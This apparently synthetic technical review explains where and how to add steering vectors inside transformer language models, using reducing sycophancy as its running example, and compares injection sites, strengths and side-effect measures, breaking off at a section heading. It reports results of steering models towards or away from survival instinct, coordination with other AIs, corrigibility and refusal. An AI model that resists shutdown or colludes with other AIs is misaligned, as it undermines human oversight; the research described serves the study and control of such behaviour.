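# Where to inject a control signal in a language model: components, precision and side effects

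## Where a control signal can enter a language model

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs. A developer adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the activations the model computes as it produces an answer, which shifts the answer towards or away from some behaviour. The model's weights stay the same, and the developer can turn the steering off between answers. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) names layer outputs and attention-head outputs as the usual places to add the vector, and reports no broad consensus on the best place.

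Suppose a chat model is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users who are wrong and praises work that does not deserve it. Its developer wants to reduce this without changing anything else, including the model's knowledge, arithmetic and readiness to refuse harmful requests. The developer has to pick an injection site, which consists of a component of the model, a layer, and the token positions at which to add the control vector. Following one token through one layer helps show the options.

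### One token through one layer

A transformer splits text into tokens and gives each token a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2 model, it has 768 numbers per token. In a prompt where a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks the model to confirm it, $h_t$ denotes the residual stream at the last token, position $t$, as it enters a layer.

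The layer first normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard size, so that from here on its direction matters more than its length:

$$z_t=\mathrm{LN}(h_t)$$

The result is the input to attention. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head multiplies $z_t$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t=z_tW_q,\qquad k_t=z_tW_k,\qquad v_t=z_tW_v$$

The head compares the query of the current token with the keys of all tokens up to that point. A softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights ($d'$ is the length of the query and key vectors):

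$$A_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d'})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d'})},\qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}A_{ti}\,v_i$$

Attention is the only step in the layer where information moves between tokens. A head that put most of its weight on the user's claim about Sydney would carry information about the user's opinion to the place where the answer begins.

Next comes the output projection. Every head has its own slice $W_o$ of this matrix, which translates the short head output into the longer residual stream. The layer sums the contributions of all $H$ heads and adds them to the stream:

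$$a_t=\sum_{j=1}^{H}o_t^{(j)}W_o^{(j)},\qquad g_t=h_t+a_t$$

The MLP then processes each token separately, and the layer adds its output too:

$$h'_t=g_t+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(g_t)),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)=\big(\phi(xW_g)\odot xW_u\big)W_d$$

The formula on the right is the gated form used in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to one projection of the input and multiplies the result, element by element, by another projection. The new $h'_t$ enters the next layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

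### The injection sites

Each symbol in these equations marks a place where a developer can add a vector.

| Injection site | Symbol | What a fixed vector changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Attention input | $z_t$ | queries, keys and values of every head in the layer |
| Query | $q_t$ | the attention weights of one head |
| Key | $k_t$ | nothing: a constant in every key cancels in the softmax |
| Value | $v_t$ | the output of one head |
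| Head output | $o_t$ | the residual stream, through that head's slice of the output projection |
| Attention output | $a_t$ | the residual stream after attention |
| Residual stream after attention | $g_t$ | the MLP's input and the stream itself |
| MLP input | $\mathrm{LN}(g_t)$ | the MLP's output only |
| MLP output | $\mathrm{MLP}(\cdot)$ | the residual stream after the layer |
| Residual stream after the layer | $h'_t$ | every component of all later layers |

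Some of these sites are arithmetically equivalent. Adding a fixed vector to $a_t$ or to $g_t$ gives the same sum, and the same holds for the MLP output and $h'_t$. Gemma 2 is an exception because it normalises the attention and MLP outputs again before adding them to the stream. In experiments, the vectors for two equivalent sites differ because researchers compute them from different activations. A vector added to a head's output also ends up in the stream. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026), a study of steering in models that take sound as input, expresses this as multiplying the head's vector by that head's slice of the output projection and adding the product to the stream after attention. Adding the same vector to every value shifts the head's output by exactly that vector, because the attention weights sum to one.

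Intervening on values, head outputs or the attention output amounts to adding a vector to the residual stream, and that vector can only point in directions the chosen heads write to. Adding a vector to the attention input or the queries changes the attention weights, and therefore which tokens contribute. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that adding a vector to the residual stream before a layer changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together, which makes its effect on attention hard to isolate.

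Naming the injection site also does not identify which path carries the effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines vectors trained with reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. One vector, added to the residual stream at the penultimate layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could have acted through attention but acted mainly through the MLP and the final scoring of tokens. A vector trained directly on the stream after attention reached a mean accuracy of 38.8, matching the original.

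*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes a reasonable case that the residual stream is the best site. It examines which site lets steering imitate fine-tuning (further training of the weights). The paper compares first-order expansions of the gated MLP for a small change in its input and for small changes in its weights. The two differ only by a term from the change in the final matrix $W_d$. An addition after the MLP can reproduce this term, but an addition before it cannot. In the Llama model measured, the MLP accounted for only 40–70% of the size of the layer's output, and a correction at the MLP alone misses what fine-tuning does to attention. The paper therefore chooses to steer the residual stream at $h'_t$. Steering there came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters.

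This result is about how much an adjustment can change, but the developer with the sycophantic model needs to change one behavior and leave the rest alone. Adila and colleagues train their adjustment on a task, let it depend on the activation, and count it as successful if the model does the task as well as a fine-tuned model would. A site where an adjustment can change almost anything suits that goal, but it may be a poor place to change a single behavior.

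### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe needs two sets of texts, one with the behaviour and one without. The developer runs the model on both, records the activations at the chosen site, and subtracts one mean from the other:

$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i^{+}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i^{-}$$

Torop and colleagues record the activation at the last token of each text. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over all tokens of the response.

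An invented two-dimensional example illustrates the recipe. The first number rises with flattery and the second with the length of the answer. The example uses three pairs of answers to the same questions.

| Question | Sycophantic answer | Plain answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

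The steering vector is (3, 1). Subtracting it from a new activation of (5, 3) gives (2, 2), which has about as little flattery as the plain answers. The subtraction also shortens the answer, because the sycophantic examples happened to be longer on average. *LocUS* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness of mean differences, because the vector captures every difference between the two sets of texts and steering injects all of them. Some side effects are therefore in the vector before anyone chooses a site.

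Mean differences remain popular because the alternatives do worse. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the single vector that minimises the average squared distance between the shifted negative examples and their positive partners. This average measures how well a vector reproduces the examples, including their accidental differences in length. In the example it is 0.67 for (3, 1) and 1.67 for (3, 0), although the developer wants (3, 0). Another method uses the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction in which they vary most. Here all three differences contain 3 units of flattery and vary only in length, so that method returns (0, 1) and misses the flattery. A third option is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the vector, which tends to give a sensible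 direction with the wrong magnitude.

Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, at the same layer and with a strength tuned separately for each method. The mean difference performed best on all seven. For refusal, the model gave the desired answer an average probability of 87.5% with the mean difference, 79.2% with the classifier and 64.5% with the principal component of the differences.

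Sparse autoencoders offer another source of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features out of a very large learned set:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad \text{with most } f_i=0$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$, and researchers try to label it by looking at the texts on which it is active. To steer the model, they add a chosen $d_i$ to the activation. The feature sets are large. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses autoencoders with 262,000 features each to trace an injected vector through later layers. Izawa and colleagues list three drawbacks for steering: the autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, their features often track single tokens or local context, and a new random seed can produce different features.

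### Steering strength

At run time the developer adds the vector with a multiplier, the steering strength $\alpha$:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha s$$

A positive strength promotes the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it. In the example, a strength of −1 moved (5, 3) to (2, 2). A strength of −4 would move it to (−7, −1), far from any activation in the data. The normalisation step makes this worse because it fixes the size of the vector. As $\alpha s$ grows, the rest of $h$ makes up a smaller share of the vector, and in the limit the next layer receives only the steering direction and nothing about the user's question. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes rotating the activation towards the steering direction instead, since addition changes the activation's length as well as its direction.

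Damage from a control signal shows up quickly in generated text, but neither the damage nor the wanted change necessarily grows smoothly with the signal's strength. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) steered the restaurant comment "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment. Strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 had no effect. At 1.5, GPT-2 produced "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2.0 it produced a clean "the taste is unpleasant."

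The strength of a control signal has no common unit. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that judges hazards in images, defines a strength of 1 as one mean difference between frightening and neutral scenes. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) multiplies a vector of length one by the average length of the residual stream. In the layers that *FearCaut-Qwen* reports, the stream has a length of about 244 to 391, and the mean differences have lengths of about 33 to 59. A nominal strength of 1 would thus be about seven times larger under the second convention. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) reports that deeper layers need less strength for the same effect and saturate sooner.

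Adding a large vector to a model's activations may disturb the model whatever the vector's direction. Careful researchers therefore repeat the intervention with random vectors of the same length, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) does, and attribute to the steering vector only the difference between its effect and theirs.

### Early work

Researchers used this kind of vector arithmetic on word embeddings and image generators before applying it inside language models. In an image generator, for example, one direction could add a smile to a face. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2 with a small classifier or a list of topic words. Before choosing each new token, their method computed how to change the stored keys and values of earlier tokens to make the wanted attribute more likely, then took three to ten small steps in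 that direction. They already described how stronger steering trades fluency for control. With stronger steering, and without picking the best of several samples, the share of texts on the requested topic rose from 11.1% to 46.9%, while human ratings of fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. Controlling sentiment reduced fluency more, from 3.54 to 2.79, while accuracy rose from 19.3% to 39.6%.

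The term "steering vector" comes from the 2022 work of Subramani and colleagues. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces that work to a 2019 study on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. The 2022 work tested whether one vector, found by optimisation, could make a frozen model write out a given sentence exactly, and it was also an early comparison of injection sites. On a scale where 100 means perfect recovery, a vector added at every step scored 100 after attention in layer 6 of GPT-2's 12 layers and 100 after the MLP in layer 7, but 34.0 at the initial embedding and 6.7 just before the final scoring of tokens. Injection in the middle of the network was clearly better, and the choice between attention and MLP made no difference on this test. Side effects were not considered, since the only goal was to produce a single sentence.

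*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computes a steering vector without optimisation. It takes the activations for a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set from the other, and adds the result to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, a vector for weddings added at the best layer produced wedding talk in over 90% of completions, against about 2% without steering. The effect was present from the first layer, peaked at the sixth and then declined. The vector left the model's predictions on unrelated text about as good as before. Steering the OPT model to reduce toxicity lowered the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

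### Measuring precision

The target effect is how strongly the intended behaviour appears after steering. Researchers mostly use another language model to score it. Torop and colleagues use GPT-4o to rate each answer from 1 to 4 for behaviours such as power-seeking, and Izawa and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini to rate six traits, including sycophancy, from 0 to 100.

Everything else that changes is a side effect. Coherence is whether the steered text is grammatical and makes sense as an answer. Torop and colleagues measure the share of degraded answers, and Izawa and colleagues use a second scale of 0 to 100. Utility is performance on unrelated tasks, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects) or IFEval (instructions that a program can check were followed). Shifts in other behaviours are also side effects. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy would be unsuitable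 for the developer if it also made the model curt or more willing to help with a crime.

Multiple-choice scores and perplexity can fail to show that steering has made a model's text incoherent. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B through the residual stream, MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. IFEval scores did decline, but only after coherence had collapsed. Perplexity, measured here as how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, did not reliably track the collapse either. Multiple-choice tests probably miss the problem because a one-letter answer leaves little room for incoherence. Older claims that a method preserves general ability, if based only on such tests, are therefore weak evidence that the steered model can still write a coherent paragraph.

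With a score for the target effect and one for a side effect, the developer can steer at many strengths and plot one score against the other to get a trade-off curve for each site. Sites have to be compared by these curves rather than at equal strength, because the same strength can have a larger effect at one site than at another. Suppose that at strength 2, site A lowers sycophancy from 70 to 50 with coherence at 95, while site B lowers it to 30 with coherence at 75. If site A at strength 5 also lowers sycophancy to 30, but with coherence at 90, then site A does less damage for the same target effect.

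Differences in practice are about this large. Izawa and colleagues used a strength of 2.5 to probe whole attention and MLP outputs and 7.5 to probe single heads. Torop and colleagues found that they could use strengths three to eight times as large on queries as on values before answers degraded.

There are two ways to make the comparison fair: hold the target effect equal and compare the damage, or cap the damage and compare the target effect. Torop and colleagues cap it. For power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility they allow each site any strength that leaves at most 3% of validation answers degraded, and then compare the best scores on separate test questions. The cap is simple, but it looks at one point on each curve, and the curves can cross, so that a different cap would pick a different winner. Izawa and colleagues average over a range instead. If $t(c)$ is the highest trait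 score that a site reaches with coherence of at least $c$, its overall score is

$$\frac{1}{c_{\max}-80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}}t(c)\,dc$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest coherence that every site in the comparison can reach. This rewards a site that does well across the whole usable range. Both procedures still match the sites on coherence alone, and a site that wins on that basis can lose on arithmetic or instruction following, so the developer needs a separate curve for each thing that is supposed to stay the same.

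## Adding a vector to the residual stream

The residual stream is the most common injection site, and the developer with the sycophantic model would probably try it first. Many later studies copy the version in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023). They steered the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy.

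### Contrastive Activation Addition

Panickssery and colleagues build a vector for each of seven behaviours from two-option questions. Each question appears twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. The two texts differ by a single token, so accidental differences such as length are unlikely to affect the vector. The researchers record the residual stream at the answer letter, average the differences between the paired texts over all questions, and rescale the vectors so that the behaviours are comparable. At run time, they multiply the vector by the steering strength and add it at every token after the user's prompt.

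They chose the layer by steering each one in turn, with strengths of −1 and 1, and finding where the answers to 50 held-out questions changed most. This was layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and usually layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model.

The table shows the vectors' effects on the 13B model. The first three columns of numbers give the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The last two give the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU, which was 0.63 without steering.

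| Behaviour | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 | MMLU at −1 | MMLU at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Short-sighted reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
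| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

On multiple-choice questions, six of the seven vectors worked in both directions, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score instead of raising it. In free text, the sycophancy vector worked in both directions on the 7B model. GPT-4's average sycophancy rating, on a ten-point scale, was 0.26 with the vector subtracted, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with the vector added. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but almost none in free text, where the three ratings were between 4.60 and 4.62.

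Subtracting the sycophancy vector, as a developer would to reduce sycophancy, lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.05. Panickssery and colleagues had rewritten the questions to have two options, so guessing scores 0.50, and the unsteered model scored only 0.13 higher. The drop was more than a third of that margin, so their conclusion that steering does not significantly affect MMLU is generous. The test had 570 questions, so a change of a point or two could be noise, but subtracting a behaviour's vector lowered the score for six of the seven behaviours. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, subtracting the sycophancy vector slightly improved the score.

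Both GPT-4 and human readers found that the quality of free text fell at larger strengths, so the researchers restricted the range of strengths. This limit keeps the text readable, but developers cannot tell from it how much quality they would lose with each further reduction in sycophancy.

### Why the effect spreads

The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added after one layer is part of the input to every later layer. If layers are numbered from 0, steering the 7B model after layer 13 affects the remaining 18 layers, each with 32 heads. One vector therefore changes the queries, keys and values of 576 heads and the inputs of 18 MLPs. These include the heads and MLPs that deal with flattery, but also those that do arithmetic or keep track of what the user asked.

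The effect on attention depends on which tokens receive the vector. If $\delta_q$ and $\delta_k$ are the shifts in query and key, the score between the current token $t$ and an earlier token $i$ becomes

$$(q_t+\delta_q)\cdot(k_i+\delta_k)=q_t\cdot k_i+\delta_q\cdot k_i+q_t\cdot\delta_k+\delta_q\cdot\delta_k$$

If we add the vector at every token, the last two terms are about the same for all $i$, apart from differences in the norm of the residual stream and the rotation that Llama models use to encode position. The softmax cancels them, and attention changes mainly through $\delta_q\cdot k_i$. Contrastive Activation Addition adds the vector only at the answer's tokens, so only their keys shift. The last two terms then raise or lower the scores of those tokens relative to the prompt. As a side effect, the model may attend more or less to the question as it writes.

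A vector added to the residual stream reaches every later component but may act through only some of them. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies refusal in Gemma 2 2B and computes what a steering vector contributes directly to the output of each later attention head. Projecting these contributions onto the vocabulary shows which words they promote. For some heads but not others, vectors from different steering methods promoted the same words. The best method of setting a vector's entries to zero preserved the steering effect until about 85% of them had been removed.

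*Small Vectors, Big Effects* studies a vector that improves mathematical reasoning. Part of the improvement disappeared when the vector skipped the attention step of its layer. Adding the vector to the values of a single head restored that part, so the improvement did not depend on changes to the attention weights. Ordinary steering of the residual stream also changes the attention weights in every head of the layer. Those changes could cause side effects and, at least for this vector, are not needed for the improvement.

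### What normalisation does to a large vector

An invented example shows how quickly a large vector crowds out the rest of the stream once the next layer normalises it. The stream has length 100, the steering vector has length 10, and the two are at right angles. After normalisation to length one, the two components are:

| Strength | Steering component | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
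| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Raising the steering strength from 50 to 100 increases the steering component after normalisation by about 1% and halves everything else, including information about the question. Normalisation therefore limits the steering component but does not preserve the rest of the stream. Later layers cannot restore what is lost, because they compute their outputs from normalised inputs, so those outputs are limited in size and barely change a very long stream. As the steering strength grows without limit, the model's next-token probabilities become the same for every prompt.

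Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive this kind of limit for a transformer, and they also explain what happens at moderate strengths. For the second task they use a much simpler model, which assigns each context a vector and turns that vector directly into scores for the next token. They assume that it has learned its training data perfectly. Under these assumptions, steering with a mean difference multiplies the probability of each token $z$ in context $c$ by an exponential factor:

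$$p_\alpha(z\mid c)=\frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

$M(z)$ is the average log-probability of token $z$ in contexts with the behaviour minus its average log-probability in contexts without the behaviour. Suppose a model is about to describe a user's essay and has three candidate words, "brilliant" with $M=2$, "good" with $M=1$ and "flawed" with $M=-1$.

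| Strength | "brilliant" | "good" | "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the steering strength increases, the probability of nearly every token rises and then falls. When steering towards flattery, for example, even the probability of "good" eventually falls, because "brilliant" overtakes it. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens that belong to it, so there is a range of strengths in which the model favours the concept and still has several words to choose from. Above that range, the probability concentrates on the few tokens with the highest $M$. The position of each peak depends on the context, so a single fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

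The simple model has no later layers and treats a concept as a fixed set of words, which describes sycophancy poorly. The researchers still found the predicted rise and fall in experiments on eleven language models, from a small GPT to recent ones.

### Choosing a layer

Two findings from the Llama 2 experiments suggest why the middle layers work best. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, examples with and without a behaviour separated about a third of the way through the model, often suddenly. For refusal in the 7B model, this happened at layer 10. The researchers also took the vector computed at layer 13 and added it at other layers. It still worked, and worked better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the information for further processing, so it is too late to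 change it.

If that is right, the layer that gives the cleanest vector may not be the best layer to inject it into. A developer could take the vector from layer 13 and test whether injecting it at a lower layer works better.

Panickssery and colleagues point out a weakness in their layer search. They used the same strength at every layer, although the length of the stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. A layer could therefore have done badly because its strength was wrong. This might also explain some of the decline after layer 17, since a vector of fixed length is added to an ever longer stream, but gradual growth does not easily explain a steep drop.

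*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extends the one-layer-at-a-time search to the 70B model, for refusal only. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) spreads the vector across layers with learned weights. The developer no longer has to search for a single layer, but any side effects are harder to trace because the vector enters at more places.

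### Choosing the tokens

Contrastive Activation Addition steers every token of the answer, and the 70B study also steers every token of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that neither needs to steer so many tokens. They thought the repeated additions limit how strong the vector can be before text quality drops, and that steering a few well-chosen tokens might give a better trade-off.

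In the sentence-recovery experiments of 2022, adding a vector at every step in the middle layers of GPT-2 gave perfect recovery. Adding it only at the first step did nearly as well, with scores of 99.8 after attention in layer 6 and 99.3 after the MLP in layer 7 in the table Subramani reprints. Adding the vector at all layers did not help, and it reduced recovery to 91.7 when only the first step was steered. However, an optimiser had tailored each vector to one sentence, so a mean-difference vector for a general behaviour may need to be added at more steps.

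In *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Viteri (2024) tried to make a model reason step by step without asking it to. They ran the model on about 300 questions, with an instruction either to think step by step or to answer immediately, and took the difference between the mean activations under the two instructions. They compared adding this vector once, while the model read the prompt, with adding it at every step of generation. A search over layers and strengths gave quite different settings for the two methods.

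| Model | Injection | Layer | Strength | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | written instruction only | – | – | 73.9 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | once | 16 | 20 | 79.2 | 64.2 | 81.2 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | every step | 13 | 1 | 78.3 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | written instruction only | – | – | 50.7 | 49.0 | 60.8 | 40.0 | 50.1 |
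| Mistral 7B | once | 15 | 10 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 66.6 | 38.7 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B | every step | 10 | 0.5 | 48.2 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 51.4 |

In both models, the vector added once is twenty times as strong as the one added at every step. A single addition to the prompt can influence later words only through attention to the altered keys and values, whereas adding a vector at every step changes each new token directly, 100 times in a 100-token answer.

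The averages are nearly identical, which suggests that one strong injection can have the same effect as many weak ones. But in Mistral, single injection scores 3.9 points higher on ARC, a set of science questions, and 4.1 points lower on MMLU. The layer changed along with the number of injections, so the experiment doesn't show which caused these differences.

Zhang and Viteri also report little about side effects. Their benchmarks measure the reasoning that the vector was supposed to improve, and they give only their impression that the steered text remained fluent. A single injection has the advantage of leaving the rest of the answer untouched, but they have not shown that the model writes better text as a result.

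### Persona vectors and steering during training

The method in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) starts from the name and a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model writes pairs of opposing system prompts, a set of questions and a scoring guide. The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. The persona vector is the difference in its mean residual-stream activations over the answer tokens between the two kinds of prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generate their prompts in the same way.

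Like Panickssery and colleagues, Chen and colleagues try steering at different layers and choose one where steering strongly affects the trait. They also steer at each step of generation. Depending on the trait, adding the vector made the model more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to invent facts, and larger strengths had larger effects.

*Persona Vectors* also tests steering during training. It fine-tunes models on data that strengthens a trait and compares two ways of preventing the change. The first trains as usual and subtracts the persona vector at run time. The second adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. Adding a sycophancy vector during training can produce a less sycophantic model than ordinary fine-tuning because the weights don't have to learn the shift the vector already supplies. Suppose the data would shift the activations by (3, 1), where the 3 is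 sycophancy and the 1 is something the developer wants to teach. If the vector supplies (3, 0), the weights only have to learn (0, 1), so removing the vector after training also removes the sycophancy.

Both procedures kept the trait down. Subtracting the vector at run time lowered MMLU accuracy, with larger drops at larger strengths, whereas steering during training preserved accuracy much better. In the two-dimensional arithmetic, both should give the same result, because (3, 1) minus (3, 0) is also (0, 1). The difference probably comes from effects the arithmetic leaves out. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, and subtracting one constant vector at one layer cannot undo all of those changes. The subtraction also shifts the activations at every token, including those unrelated to the trait.

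The loss at run time seems to conflict with the near-constant MMLU scores that Izawa and colleagues measured under residual-stream steering, but Chen and colleagues were correcting models that fine-tuning had already changed, which may need a stronger intervention. A developer can steer during training only if there is still a training run to change, so the remaining option for a finished model is to subtract the vector at run time.

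### The residual stream against other sites

Im and Li provide the most direct evidence in favour of adding the vector to the residual stream. In the 7B Llama 2 chat model, they computed mean-difference vectors at four places in each layer, taking the attention output and the MLP output each before and after it was added to the stream. They measured how much each vector raised the probability of the desired multiple-choice answer. Performance rose towards layer 13 and then declined, and the stream at the end of the layer tended to do best.

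This is good evidence about where to compute a vector, but weaker evidence about where to add one. Adding the same vector just before or just after an addition to the stream has the same effect, so any difference between two such places must come from the vectors. A vector computed from the stream contains the contributions of all layers so far, while one computed from an MLP output contains only that MLP's contribution. The stream vector therefore likely has a larger norm and represents the behaviour more completely.

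The comparison of sites does not measure coherence or general ability, but Im and Li found a different side effect of steering the residual stream. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer, the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 6.6 to 53.3 percentage points (33.5 for refusal). The vector from a trained classifier, which did worse overall, raised the probability on the same questions by 1.4 to 12.4 points.

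The flattery example from earlier helps explain this. Subtracting (3, 1) from a sycophantic answer at (4, 3) gives (1, 2), which is close to the plain answers. But subtracting it from a plain answer at (1, 1) gives (−2, 0), which resembles neither group. The developer would do better to steer only when the model is about to flatter someone.

*Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests several injection sites on a task where side effects could hurt a patient. Models that write chest X-ray reports often write "no interval change" when given only one image, because their training reports are full of comparisons with earlier scans. To suppress these phrases without losing medical findings, the researchers computed a direction for each kind of comparison, such as "improved" or "worsened".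 They then made the directions perpendicular to one another and averaged them, so that the shared style of comparison would remain and the medical content would mostly cancel.

For most sites they restored the original length after adding the vector:

$$\tilde h=\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h/\lVert h\rVert+\lambda v}{\big\lVert\,h/\lVert h\rVert+\lambda v\,\big\rVert}$$

A strength $\lambda$ of −0.3 thus means a push 30% as long as the activation. The table compares injection after every layer of BiomedGPT, including the embedding, with injection at the attention outputs. Each row uses the best strength for that site. The hallucination score comes from a classifier that detects references to earlier scans. The cue-word share is the proportion of the text made up of words such as "unchanged", and clinical F1 measures agreement on 14 medical labels.

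| Test set | Injection site | Hallucination score | Cue-word share | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | none | 0.237 | 0.8% | 0.224 |
| MIMIC-CXR | all layers | 0.231 | 0.5% | 0.315 |
| MIMIC-CXR | attention outputs | 0.189 | 0.8% | 0.321 |
| CheXpert Plus | none | 0.223 | 15.8% | 0.303 |
| CheXpert Plus | all layers | 0.163 | 13.8% | 0.308 |
| CheXpert Plus | attention outputs | 0.153 | 17.2% | 0.323 |
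| IU-Xray | none | 0.198 | 16.6% | 0.412 |
| IU-Xray | all layers | 0.124 | 12.0% | 0.416 |
| IU-Xray | attention outputs | 0.188 | 14.4% | 0.434 |

Whether to inject at the attention outputs or at all layers depends on which measure of hallucination one trusts. Li and colleagues prefer the attention outputs, which do better on the classifier's score on two of the three test sets and have the higher clinical F1 on all three. But injection at all layers removes more cue words on every test set, and on IU-Xray it lowers the hallucination score about seven times as much.

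The F1 figures also call for caution. Another variant, which placed the vector in front of the report as an artificial token, raised F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.224 to 0.295 without changing the hallucination score or the cue-word share. Most of the apparent clinical gain on that test set can therefore occur without any suppression of the unwanted phrases. The gap of 0.006 between the two sites is also too small to be strong evidence that one is better.

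Adding a single large vector to the start token at the first layer gave lower clinical F1 than steering the attention outputs in all three sets, and it raised the hallucination score on CheXpert Plus from 0.223 to 0.296. The method also transferred poorly to other models. In a smaller report-writing model, the same kind of vector made the hallucination score slightly worse, whether it was added at all layers or at the finer sites. In LLaVA-Med, it had almost no effect.

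The evidence for steering the residual stream is less favourable for sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering single layers of the residual stream or the MLP sometimes stopped the model from giving in to the user, but often degraded its output, and the effect did not grow steadily with strength. Steering several MLP layers at once could produce text such as "Einstein, but Einstein...". Steering attention heads gave steadier control, consistent with Izawa and colleagues' finding that three heads can be used to steer a persona with less loss of coherence.

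These results are compatible with those of Im and Li, who compared the sites on multiple-choice answers, where incoherence hardly shows. A vector that reaches everything downstream can do damage in many more ways when the model is writing a paragraph of advice to a user.

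## Choosing attention heads by their causal effect

A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 attention heads. A developer who steers heads instead of the residual stream can leave most of them alone, but must first choose which to steer. An early rule picks the heads whose outputs contain information about the behaviour, and a newer one picks the heads whose outputs change the answer. Other rules are based on the geometry of head outputs or the risk that steering a head draws attention away from the tokens a task needs. Similar rules exist for choosing which components' weights to edit.

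### Inference-Time Intervention

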